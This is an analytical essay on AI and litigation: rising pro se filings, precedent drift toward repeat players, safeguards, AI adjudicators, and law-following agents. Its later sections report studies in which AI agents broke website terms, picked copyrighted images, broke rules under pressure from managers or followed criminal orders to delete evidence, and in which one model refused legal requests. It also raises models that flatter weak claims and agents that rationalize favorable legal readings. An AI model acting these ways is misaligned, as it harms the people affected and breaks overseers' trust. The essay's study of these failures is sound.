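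People without lawyers have had the most to gain from cheap AI, and they now bring a larger share of civil cases in American federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson 2026) analyzes about 2.8 million civil filings from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Pro se plaintiffs, who represent themselves, brought 11.33% of cases before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.94% after it. Their share reached 22.30% in the last quarter of the data. The average number of pro se cases rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while the number brought by lawyers fell slightly.

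The share had been almost flat before 2022 and climbed faster and faster afterward, as expected if people were gradually learning to use a new tool. That pattern doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, so Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI in the text of 12,842 complaints from two large categories, civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases under other statutes. He flagged complaints with unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many of the words that AI models overuse. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also met this test, so the useful figure is the increase, which was 13.9 percentage points among complaints not written on a court's form.

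The flagged complaints looked more professional, with 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.40 in the others, but they did no better in court.

| Complaints filed after ChatGPT's release and not on a court's form | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
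| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in win rates means very little, because the 6.4% is three wins in 47 cases. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, but it covers only cases that had ended. Many recent cases were still pending, and cases that end quickly tend to be weak.

The extra dismissals have two plausible explanations. AI may write fluent legal prose without including the specific facts that a federal complaint needs. Or it may encourage people to file claims they would otherwise have dropped, perhaps by agreeing too readily that they have a good case. Cohen-Sasson can't distinguish between the two. If the second is right, AI may not have harmed anyone's case, since without it these people would not have sued and would have recovered nothing. The number of people who win could even rise if many more sue and the win rate stays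 the same.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) gives a reason to expect the first explanation to still hold as models improve. The paper distinguishes legal reasoning (applying the law to a well-formed question) from lawyering, which includes working out what the question is. Most legal tests of AI use questions that experts have already cleaned up, but a person without a lawyer has to supply the facts herself and may not know which ones matter.

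An injured warehouse worker who asks a model for legal help might write three angry paragraphs about her manager and never mention that somebody removed a barrier the week before her injury. The model could reason very well about what she wrote and still miss her best argument. A lawyer would have asked about the barrier and included it in the prompt. So the people who already have lawyers may gain the most as models get better at reasoning.

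Lou and Shin add that some training may make this worse. They cite research in which training models to reason better made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they lacked the necessary information. The worker would get a confident answer based on a guess and be less able than a lawyer to notice the mistake.

Their own experiment is only a small illustration, as they admit. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a law exam benchmark, added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery, and found that accuracy generally fell. They used three small models that were already old. The strongest current models probably cope much better with typing errors, although a missing fact is a different kind of problem.

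Other tests support the distinction between reasoning and lawyering. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of Chinese law, most strong models scored higher on exam questions than on consultations, where they had to work out what the user wanted and organize the facts. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports that 23 models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services. In the immigration test, models that asked the user more questions did not give better legal guidance.

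This evidence does not show that the gap is widening. To find out, we would have to give successive models the same problems in a lawyer's words and in a client's, and see which scores rose faster. The gap also might not be permanent, because an AI that was superhuman at interviewing as well as arguing would ask the worker about the barrier.

### The weak claim with better AI

The weak warehouse claim, in which the claimant had a 30% chance of winning $100,000, shows how the cost and quality of argument interact. Better AI can change both that chance and the cost of a trial.

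| Who has better AI | Chance of winning | Cost of a trial | Value of a trial to the person suing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | $20,000 | $10,000 | Trial |
| Only the operator | 20% | $20,000 | $0 | She drops the claim |
| The operator, while the claimant has a cheaper but weaker AI | 20% | $2,000 | $18,000 | Trial |
| The operator and a public enforcer, equally | 30% | $2,000 | −$172,000, counting later claims | The enforcer looks for a stronger claim |

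If only the operator has the better AI, the claim disappears. That is bad for the claimant, but it doesn't change the legal standard, because no court issues a ruling. The operator also loses the $260,000 it would have expected to gain from a trial at a 20% chance, nearly all of it from the effect on later claims.

Once the claimant's own AI cuts her costs to $2,000, the claim is worth bringing again. The operator still prefers a trial to any settlement she would accept, and it now wins four times out of five. Cheap legal help gives her a real chance of compensation, but it also gives the operator favorable precedents it would otherwise lack.

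This effect could be large across many claims. Suppose the claimants' chances of winning are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and AI changes only the claimants' trial costs. When a trial cost each side $20,000, claims with a 20% to 46% chance went to trial. If the claimant's cost falls to $2,000, that range widens to 2% to 48%. Trials rise from 26 to about 46 per 100 claims, and the operator's share of wins rises from 67% to 75%. If each decision moves the standard one point toward the winner, the net drift toward the operator over those 100 claims rises from about 9 points to about 23.

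The real increase would probably be smaller, because courts dispose of hopeless claims in short orders and say little about the standard. Nearly half of Cohen-Sasson's flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered. But the calculation shows that helping more people sue can make it harder to protect the law they sue under.

A public enforcer with equally good AI and the same stake in later claims as the operator would act like the union in the earlier example, dropping the weak claim and settling the strong one. But an enforcer is also responsible for workers in other companies' warehouses, so it may have a larger stake in a precedent. If a precedent changed its expected results in later cases by $600,000 instead of $500,000, it would want at least $308,000 to settle the strong claim. The operator would pay no more than $290,000, so the case would go to trial.

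The enforcer can't stop injured workers from bringing their own weak claims. If those claims succeed 20% of the time and the enforcer's succeed 70%, the enforcer would have to try three strong claims for every two weak ones to keep the standard where it is. A small agency might not manage that even with excellent AI, because it would still need investigators to find the strong claims and courts with time to hear them.

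### Whether argument has a ceiling

Those figures depend on the assumption that the operator's AI cuts the claimant's chance of winning from 30% to 20%. A still better AI might not be able to cut it to 10%, and then to almost nothing, because a case has only so many relevant facts and precedents. Once each side has made its best case, a more skillful lawyer can add little, and the judge has to decide between them.

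Some of the earlier evidence fits this idea, such as the finding that large legal teams do no better on appeal than small ones, other things equal. The LegalBench scores may fit it too, since the top three models are within 0.3 percentage points of each other. That could mean that they can barely improve further on questions of that kind, or that some of the official answers are debatable. But LegalBench measures whether answers are correct, and the skill of persuading a judge of something incorrect may have a higher limit or no limit.

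If there is a ceiling, the stronger side's advantage depends mostly on how close the weaker side gets to it. An operator with a superhuman AI would gain little against a claimant whose AI had already found her best argument, but could gain a lot if her AI had no information about the missing barrier. So the ceiling is most reassuring where the facts are public and the legal question is familiar.

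Extra skill could also help by changing which questions a court considers. Suppose the operator persuades the judge to ask whether its warehouse was as careful as other warehouses, instead of whether barriers would have prevented the injury. The claimant's best argument on the first question may be much weaker than her best argument on the second. A one-shotter has little reason to care which question the judge chooses, as long as she wins. A superhuman AI working for a repeat player might plan which questions to press across dozens of cases.

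Prediction software could also narrow the range of legal questions that courts decide. *Litigation Outcome Prediction* warns that software trained on past results may steer lawyers away from novel claims. For example, if nobody brings a claim about software that routes vehicles too close to workers, no judge will decide whether reasonable precautions include fixing that software.

The number of defenses also matters. Suppose the operator has several independent defenses, each with a 10% chance of defeating the claim. With one defense it wins 10% of the time, with five it wins 41% of the time, and with ten it wins 65% of the time, even though no argument has improved. The gain would be smaller in practice because real defenses overlap and judges lose patience with lawyers who raise everything. But human lawyers leave out many arguments because developing them costs too much, and AI removes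 most of that cost.

Researchers could test for a ceiling directly by taking a set of disputes over a standard, giving one side a competent brief, and giving the other side briefs from models of increasing ability. If experienced judges' decisions stopped changing once the models passed a certain level of ability, that kind of dispute would have a ceiling. The researchers should then repeat the test while letting the stronger side choose the issues, because a ceiling would offer little protection if it held only when someone else chose them.

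### When a regulator faces the better AI

A regulator facing a company with superhuman legal reasoning has advantages that no private claimant has. It can help decide what it takes to win a dispute, for example by asking the legislature to send disputes to a specialist body. It can require licenses and monitoring, which leave the company less freedom to invent conduct that the law didn't anticipate. It also controls much of the timetable, so it could spend six months testing a draft rule against the best available AI before any company saw it. A rich government might get access to models that most companies can't use.

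Companies also have advantages over regulators. They can adopt a new model within days, while an agency may need months to buy one. A company can study its opponent more easily, because the law is public and much of what the company does is private. It may need only one argument to succeed, while the regulator has to defend against all of them. The company can also keep earning money from the disputed conduct until a court stops it, and spend some of that money on lawyers and lobbying. Many laws have worked only because contesting them was too expensive for most people, and cheap AI would expose those laws to challenges that nobody has prepared for.

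On balance, regulators may have the stronger position if they use it. But most of the regulators' advantages require somebody to act before a dispute begins, while the companies already have theirs. If legal institutions barely change, the companies will probably have the advantage overall.

Standards are a good answer to the kind of gap-finding that SocioHack measured, but they work best when courts can consider unusual conduct one case at a time. If AI lets a thousand companies each produce a plausible argument that their unusual conduct was reasonable, a court has to consider each argument on its merits. That could take weeks for each one, and the conduct might continue in the meantime.

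AI developers could gain more from superhuman legal reasoning than other companies. Most companies have to buy legal advice, but an AI developer's own product can produce legal arguments. If those arguments win the developer permission to keep improving its models, the next model may produce better ones. The developer's opponents can also buy legal AI, from a competitor if necessary, so the developer would have a lasting advantage only if it kept its best model to itself, or at least used it some months before anyone else could.

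Several current American disputes involve AI developers and open-ended standards. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Courts interpret "unfair" in a case like this only if the investigation leads to a lawsuit that reaches judgment.

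Nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on November 12, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Four days later, California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state blames inadequate safeguards for an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on another company in July. Both suits were less than a month old in early December, so a final ruling on what the standards require is probably far off.

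The developers' main advantage in these disputes may be their control of the evidence rather than better argument. Judging whether a company's safeguards were adequate requires internal tests and records that only the company has. A subpoena that produces those records could help the other side more than a better brief would. The power to settle may help the developers less than it helps the warehouse operator. The nonprofits are asking the court to stop a technology, so money alone would not give them what they want, and a settlement with one developer would leave the others in court.

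## Which safeguards keep a standard from being captured

A lawmaker who wants "reasonable precautions" to keep its meaning can start by ensuring that our warehouse operator faces an opponent with a lasting stake in how courts interpret the phrase. The operator gains most from litigating to shape future rules when nobody on the other side expects a second case.

### Opponents who expect to come back

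Galanter compared reforms of the rules, the courts, the supply of lawyers and the parties themselves, and thought that changing the parties would have the most effect. New rules did little by themselves. After Detroit tenants gained new defenses against their landlords, they raised those defenses in about 3% of cases, and landlords still got everything they asked for in 97%.

He described several ways to turn one-shotters into something like a repeat player. A tenants' union can bargain and sue for its members. A society such as ASCAP can collect royalties that are too small for each composer to pursue. An interest group can sponsor cases, as the NAACP did against covenants that kept Black families out of white neighborhoods. The NAACP chose clients who suited its legal argument, which gave it a strategic advantage over the opposing neighborhood associations.

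Bringing many cases also makes selective settlement harder. A lawyer at Mobilization for Youth, a New York antipoverty program, explained that the welfare department could prevent a ruling by buying out one client. If the program brought a thousand such cases, the department would have to buy out every client, and by then it would have changed its practice regardless of the law.

The best evidence that lasting support matters is Charles Epp's *The Rights Revolution* (1998), a comparison of the United States, Canada, Britain and India that examines why courts in some countries began to decide many more individual-rights cases. India had a bill of rights and some very sympathetic judges, but few organizations could afford a long series of cases, and the number of rights cases grew only weakly. Britain had no modern bill of rights at the time, yet rights cases increased in areas where litigants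 had organized backing. Canada adopted its Charter of Rights in 1982, but Epp traced much of the growth there to advocacy groups, specialized lawyers and public funding that had begun to develop before then.

Epp measured what courts spent their time on rather than what the law came to mean, and the four countries he compared differ in many other ways. But his findings fit the bidding models, in which the law shifts in favor of whoever can keep paying to bring cases. They also suggest that a grant for a single test case would achieve little. Longer-term funding can be unreliable. Canadian governments canceled the country's main program for funding test cases in 1992 and again in 2006, and later governments revived it.

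A legislature can instead give the job to a public enforcer. Galanter considered this a weak form of organization, because officials have far too little money to enforce all the law they are responsible for. They tend to wait for complaints and treat each as an individual grievance. They also dislike suing respectable institutions. When a consumer protection official in Arizona began investigating hospital prices, the state's attorney general discovered that "anybody who is anybody serves on a hospital board of directors." He could not imagine why hospitals would ever make him sue them. An agency with this problem would probably have a record of penalizing small firms and negotiating agreements with large ones.

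An operator facing 100 claims in one class action can't lose some and still do well on average. Galanter quotes a critic of class actions who complained that a firm with $1 billion in assets will pay to avoid even a slight chance of a $2 billion judgment. This helps the claimants, but the payment usually comes in a settlement, which leaves the meaning of the standard unchanged. Companies can also use contract clauses to bar class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax, the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California doctrine that had often made such clauses unenforceable.

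Galanter also put great weight on making losing defendants pay the claimant's lawyer, since that gives lawyers a reason to specialize in claims that involve little money. A repeat player can undermine this safeguard too. In *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986), Idaho offered a class of disabled children nearly everything they had asked for if their lawyer gave up his fees, and the Supreme Court allowed it. The children did well, but a lawyer who accepts many such offers will not be able to afford to take later cases. Repeated fee waivers in one defendant's settlements would be a warning sign that the safeguard is being undermined.

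Some groups are very hard to organize. Galanter's examples were groups too large for the benefits to justify the effort, people such as shoplifters who cannot openly defend a shared interest, and people who keep changing sides, such as a careless driver who may be an accident victim next year. Even a successful organization has repeat players and one-shotters inside it. A union's officers, for example, will deal with the employer again and may not fight hard for one injured member. Before relying on organized one-shotters as a safeguard, a lawmaker should be able to name an organization that could turn down a generous settlement and still pay its lawyers.

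### Limits on burying and hardening precedent

Even if a repeat player can choose which cases to settle, the law can limit what it gains by settling. Federal courts refuse in most cases to vacate a judgment just because the parties have settled. In *Neary v. Regents* (1992), however, California's Supreme Court told appeals courts to grant settling parties' requests to vacate judgments as a rule. The legislature reversed that presumption in 1999. Before granting such a request, a California appeals court must now find no reasonable possibility that vacating the judgment will harm the public or people outside the case.

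Other laws restrict secrecy. Since 1990, Florida has barred court orders that conceal a public hazard, and since 2002 the federal trial court in South Carolina has refused to seal settlements filed with it. Neither measure creates a precedent directly, but disclosure can make settlement less attractive. In the strong warehouse claim, the operator would pay up to $290,000 to avoid a trial, and the claimant would accept as little as $50,000. If publishing the settlement added more than $2,400 to what the operator had to pay on each of the 100 later claims, no settlement would suit both sides, and the court would hear the strong claim.

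Under these limits, the claimant gives up a settlement that could have been worth several times her expected $50,000 from a trial, for the sake of a precedent that helps other people. She may also want privacy. Parties can avoid most of these limits by settling before anyone sues or by keeping the agreement out of the court's files. If filed claims fell after a disclosure law while injuries stayed the same, that would suggest parties were settling before suit to avoid the law.

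A court can also try to stop lower courts from turning its standard into rules. In *Rules Against Rulification*, Coenen (2014) distinguished permissive standards, which lower courts may make more specific, from mandatory ones, which they must apply afresh to all the circumstances of each case. He used the term "rule against rulification" for the instruction that makes a standard mandatory.

This would make playing for rules less profitable. A trial judge could still decide that painted walkways were enough in one warehouse, but no court could rule that they are always enough. If the ban reduced a ruling's effect on each later claim from $5,000 to less than $1,000, the operator would do better to settle the weak claim.

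But Coenen's main example, *Florida v. Harris* (2013), suggests that the ban can also help the stronger party. Police may search a car if they have probable cause, a standard met when there is a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Florida's highest court had held that an alert by a drug-sniffing dog was not enough unless the state produced records of the dog's training and field performance, along with evidence about its handler. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "strict evidentiary checklist" and told courts to consider all the facts with common sense. The government was the repeat player in this case, and the checklist had protected drivers. Whether a ban on rules protects one-shotters therefore depends on which side the lower courts' rules would have favored.

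Coenen also warns that these bans can freeze legal development. Lower courts can't experiment with more specific tests, so the Supreme Court learns less from them. Trial judges gain freedom, and appeals courts lose some of their power to supervise them. The law looks uniform because every court recites the same words, but the results may differ a great deal. This makes the bans a weaker safeguard if the operator's main advantage is persuading individual judges. He also considers a more extreme version, in which decisions applying a standard create no precedent at all. The operator would then have no favorable precedent to gain, but everyone else would have no guidance beyond the statute.

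We could test whether a ban is working by giving lawyers in different courts the same facts and asking them how the case would come out. If they all cite the same informal checklist, the standard has become a rule in practice despite the ban. If their answers depend mostly on which judge hears the case, the ban has probably made the law less predictable without making it fairer.

### How Congress corrected the meaning of "disability"

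When courts have changed what a standard means, the legislature can change it back. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids employers to discriminate against qualified people because of a disability, which it defined mainly as an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity. Congress left the courts to decide what "substantially" meant.

Ruth Colker found in *The Americans with Disabilities Act: A Windfall for Defendants* (1999) that employers had won more than 93% of the early reported employment cases that trial courts decided on the merits, and 84% of those that went to appeal. Because employers settle strong claims, these figures don't prove that judges read the Act narrowly, and the judges' opinions are better evidence.

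In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), twin sisters with severe nearsightedness applied to become airline pilots. They saw perfectly well with glasses, but United rejected them because their uncorrected vision fell below its minimum. The Supreme Court held that judges must take glasses and medication into account when deciding whether someone is disabled. The sisters therefore were not disabled and could not use the Americans with Disabilities Act to challenge the requirement. The majority relied partly on the Act's statement that 43 million Americans had disabilities, a number far too low to include everyone who needed glasses.

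The Court narrowed the definition further in *Toyota v. Williams* (2002). Ella Williams had developed carpal tunnel syndrome and could no longer do part of her job on an assembly line. The Court unanimously held that an impairment must prevent or severely restrict activities "of central importance to most people's daily lives," and that courts should interpret the definition strictly. It noted that she could still brush her teeth and do some household chores.

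Under these decisions, many employees could go unprotected whether or not their treatment worked. If medication controlled someone's epilepsy or diabetes, they might not be disabled enough for the Act to apply, and if it failed, they might be too ill to count as qualified. This reading suited employers, but they may not have caused it, since the justices could have reached it from the text and the 43 million figure alone.

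Disability organizations and business groups negotiated a compromise, and Congress passed the ADA Amendments Act with very little opposition in 2008. It named both decisions and rejected their reasoning. It also deleted the 43 million figure and made several specific changes:

- Courts must ignore the benefits of medication and other treatment, except ordinary glasses and contact lenses.
- A condition that comes and goes counts if it would be substantially limiting when active.
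- An employer that tests uncorrected vision must show that the job requires it.
- Courts must interpret "disability" broadly, and deciding whether someone has one "should not demand extensive analysis."

Congress corrected the standard by adding a few rules and telling judges which way to resolve doubts. Because it kept the phrase "substantially limits," the standard could still cover conditions that nobody had listed.

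Stephen Befort's *An Empirical Examination of Case Outcomes Under the ADA Amendments Act* (2013) compared decisions on employers' motions for summary judgment before and after the law was amended. Employers' success rate fell from about three quarters to less than half on whether the employee had a disability, but rose from about half to roughly 70% on whether the employee was qualified for the job.

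Perhaps judges who were skeptical of these claims had found another vague word they could use to reject them. It is also possible that judges' views had not changed, but that claims that would once have failed on the definition of disability now survived long enough for a judge to consider qualifications, and some were weak. To decide between these explanations, we would need experts to rate the employees' qualifications without knowing how the cases were decided. Either way, someone who looked only at rulings on "disability" would overestimate how much employees had gained, so it is worth tracking every open-ended term in a statute after amending one.

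Congress took nine years to correct *Sutton*, even though conditions for a correction were unusually good. The Supreme Court had announced its reading openly, in cases with sympathetic plaintiffs, and disabled people had national organizations that could negotiate with employers. If forty trial court opinions each slightly changed the meaning of "reasonable precautions," Congress would have no single decision to reject. A legislature could partly make up for this by having an agency ask a panel of judges to decide the same set of hypothetical warehouse cases every few years, and then publishing their answers.

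### AI judges that ignore sympathy

An AI adjudicator could in principle resist some of the pressures on human judges. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent favored him. The judges' decisions followed their sympathies more than the precedent. When Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o for *Judge AI* (2025), precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy hardly did. Prompts meant to make it decide more like the human judges didn't work.

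Posner and Saran repeated the exercise in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) with a traffic accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time. Some of the judges may have used their discretion to avoid a result they thought unfair, so the gap may not be entirely due to error.

An AI judge like this would be hard to befriend or intimidate. But it might also faithfully follow a precedent that a repeat player had spent years producing, which would make playing for rules more valuable. Suppose AI judges doubled the effect of a precedent on each later warehouse claim, from $5,000 to $10,000. The operator's expected gain from taking the weak claim to trial would rise from $150,000 to $350,000, and it would pay up to $490,000 instead of $290,000 to keep the strong claim away from a judge.

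Both experiments also had a legally correct answer, or at least a precedent that pointed to one. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) tested how models answer when the legal standard is only reasonableness. They put 25 short questions to 26 models, 20 times each, and surveyed 500 people. About half of the people gave reasonable amounts, and the rest gave ideal ones. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers, but several differences favored governments or companies.

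| What is the reasonable amount? | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company found liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
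| Time an employer can bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Some of this may be memory rather than bias. US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing people, and the models may have been repeating that rule. Most also said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering, which is a common statutory period. The researchers gave the models almost no context and told them not to explain themselves, whereas a judge would have a full record. Still, a warehouse worker has reason to worry about an adjudicator that starts from 5% on safety when ordinary people start from 15%.

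The models also agreed with one another much more than people did. Patel and colleagues found that the amount of variation differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers were usually more tightly clustered. This could make the law more predictable. But while an argument that exploits one human judge's blind spot may fail before the next judge, an argument that works once on a model may work every time if that model decides every warehouse case. An operator with access to the model can also try thousands of versions before filing one. Courts could draw at random from several different models and keep their exact versions private. They could also rerun each case with the quality of the two sides' briefs swapped. If the result often changed, the decisions would depend more on advocacy than on the facts.

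In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed a different test, which judges an AI judge by its opinions, regardless of how it produces them. He argued that we should be willing to let the AI decide cases if a panel of evaluators, not knowing which opinions are the AI's, finds them as persuasive as those of good human judges. The test is attractive for standards because they may have no answer key, and a written justification is most of what we ask of human judges.

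But persuading people is also what a superhuman advocate does best. An AI judge that had adopted the operator's reasoning could write an excellent opinion for the operator, and the panel would approve it. Drift makes this worse, since each of fifty opinions might be a small, persuasive step from the one before, even if nobody would have accepted the fiftieth at the start. It would help to have the AI write the best opinion it could for each side. If the panel found both equally convincing, persuasiveness would be weak evidence of who should win. The panel should also see opinions from different years on similar facts, without their dates, and say whether the same standard could explain them all.

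Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, raise a broader concern about AI systems that help make the law that governs AI. They compare this to legal endogeneity and suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and leaving consequential legal decisions to humans. These safeguards would help only if the humans could still evaluate the arguments presented to them.

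### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

The remaining safeguard is built into the operator's own AI. *Law-Following AI* proposes that agents, especially in government and other high-stakes settings, refuse illegal orders even from the people they work for. This would stop an agent from forging maintenance records or threatening a witness. It could also prevent clear violations that nobody would have taken to court.

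Current evidence suggests that AI agents don't reliably follow the law, even when it is clear. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to copy the front pages of 1,626 websites whose terms or technical instructions prohibited automated copying. When the prompt didn't mention the law, five of the six complied with the prohibition less than 5% of the time. When it included the website's terms and a strong legal warning, compliance ranged from 14% to 86%. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always refused when a user told it to ignore the terms, but it also refused on websites without a prohibition, which suggests that it was reacting to the wording of the request.

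*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) found that AI agents choosing pictures for a commercial project often picked copyrighted ones when free ones were available. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in about 38% of tasks, and in about 11% when the user asked it to respect copyright. People did about as badly without a reminder but almost never chose a copyrighted picture after one. About 45% of a sample of the agents' violations happened because the agent never checked the picture's copyright notice.

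Pressure from an employer can also lead AI models to break rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants and found large compliance failures when managers made demands or money was at stake. Stating the penalty for a violation could worsen compliance by turning a duty into a calculation of costs and benefits. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), most models in a simulated company followed a chief executive's criminal instructions, although some refused. Newer models have been released since those tested in these studies, and they may do better.

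A contested standard is harder to apply, because even an AI agent that obeys the law has to decide what the law requires. Suppose the operator tells its AI to remove the warehouse barriers and rely on painted walkways. The workers' lawyers say this would violate "reasonable precautions," and the operator's lawyers say it wouldn't. If the agent simply accepts the operator's reading, the safeguard does nothing in disputed cases like this one, where drift occurs.

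*Law-Following AI* finds it more appealing for an AI agent to predict how a court would decide than to rely on its own legal judgment. Prediction ties the agent's behavior to a human authority. An agent relying on its own judgment might reach very unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal system. The paper admits that prediction works poorly for questions that no court is ever likely to hear, including many about what the executive branch may do.

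They also recognize that an agent might predict a favorable ruling because it could cause that ruling itself. They would therefore forbid it to base its prediction on bribing or intimidating judges, hiding evidence, lying under oath or obtaining a pardon. They compare this to a federal court predicting how a state's highest court would interpret state law. The federal judges may consider the state court's earlier decisions, but not the chance that someone will bribe its swing justice.

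All of those forbidden methods are improper, and most are crimes, but excellent legal argument is neither. Suppose the operator would have a 45% chance of successfully defending the painted walkways if both sides had equally good lawyers, and a 70% chance with its superhuman AI. An agent that predicts the actual result will remove the barriers, because the operator would probably win. A sensible extension of the proposal would have the agent predict how an impartial court would rule if both sides were argued equally well. The operator's chance would then be 45%, so the agent should leave the barriers up or ask for a ruling before removing them.

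Someone would still have to check that the agent made this prediction honestly. O'Keefe and his coauthors note the need to distinguish a good-faith interpretation from a rationalization, but leave open how. One approach is to measure how much reasonable interpreters disagree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts an interpretation as reasonable if it relies on the text, has some legal or practical support and is logically consistent. It then measures a rule's ambiguity by the entropy of the interpreters' conclusions, which is higher when they are more evenly divided. If nine out of ten say the walkways are unlawful, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and if they split five to five, it is 1 bit. An agent could act on its own when the entropy is low and refer the question to a human when it is high.

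This would catch an agent that treated a disputed question as settled. But the operator could publish enough clever arguments to make a clear violation look disputed, or influence which interpreters count as reasonable. To look for this, we could compare the advice that agents built on the same model give operators and workers about the same warehouse. If the agents on both sides consistently predict that their own side would win, they are rationalizing.

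Each court decision also matters more when many agents use it to predict how courts will rule. If one judge held that painted walkways were enough, every warehouse agent in the country might approve the removal of barriers the next day. *Law-Following AI* suggests giving disputes about the law that governs these agents to panels of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. That would prevent the operator from choosing a friendly court and reduce the influence of any one judge's views.
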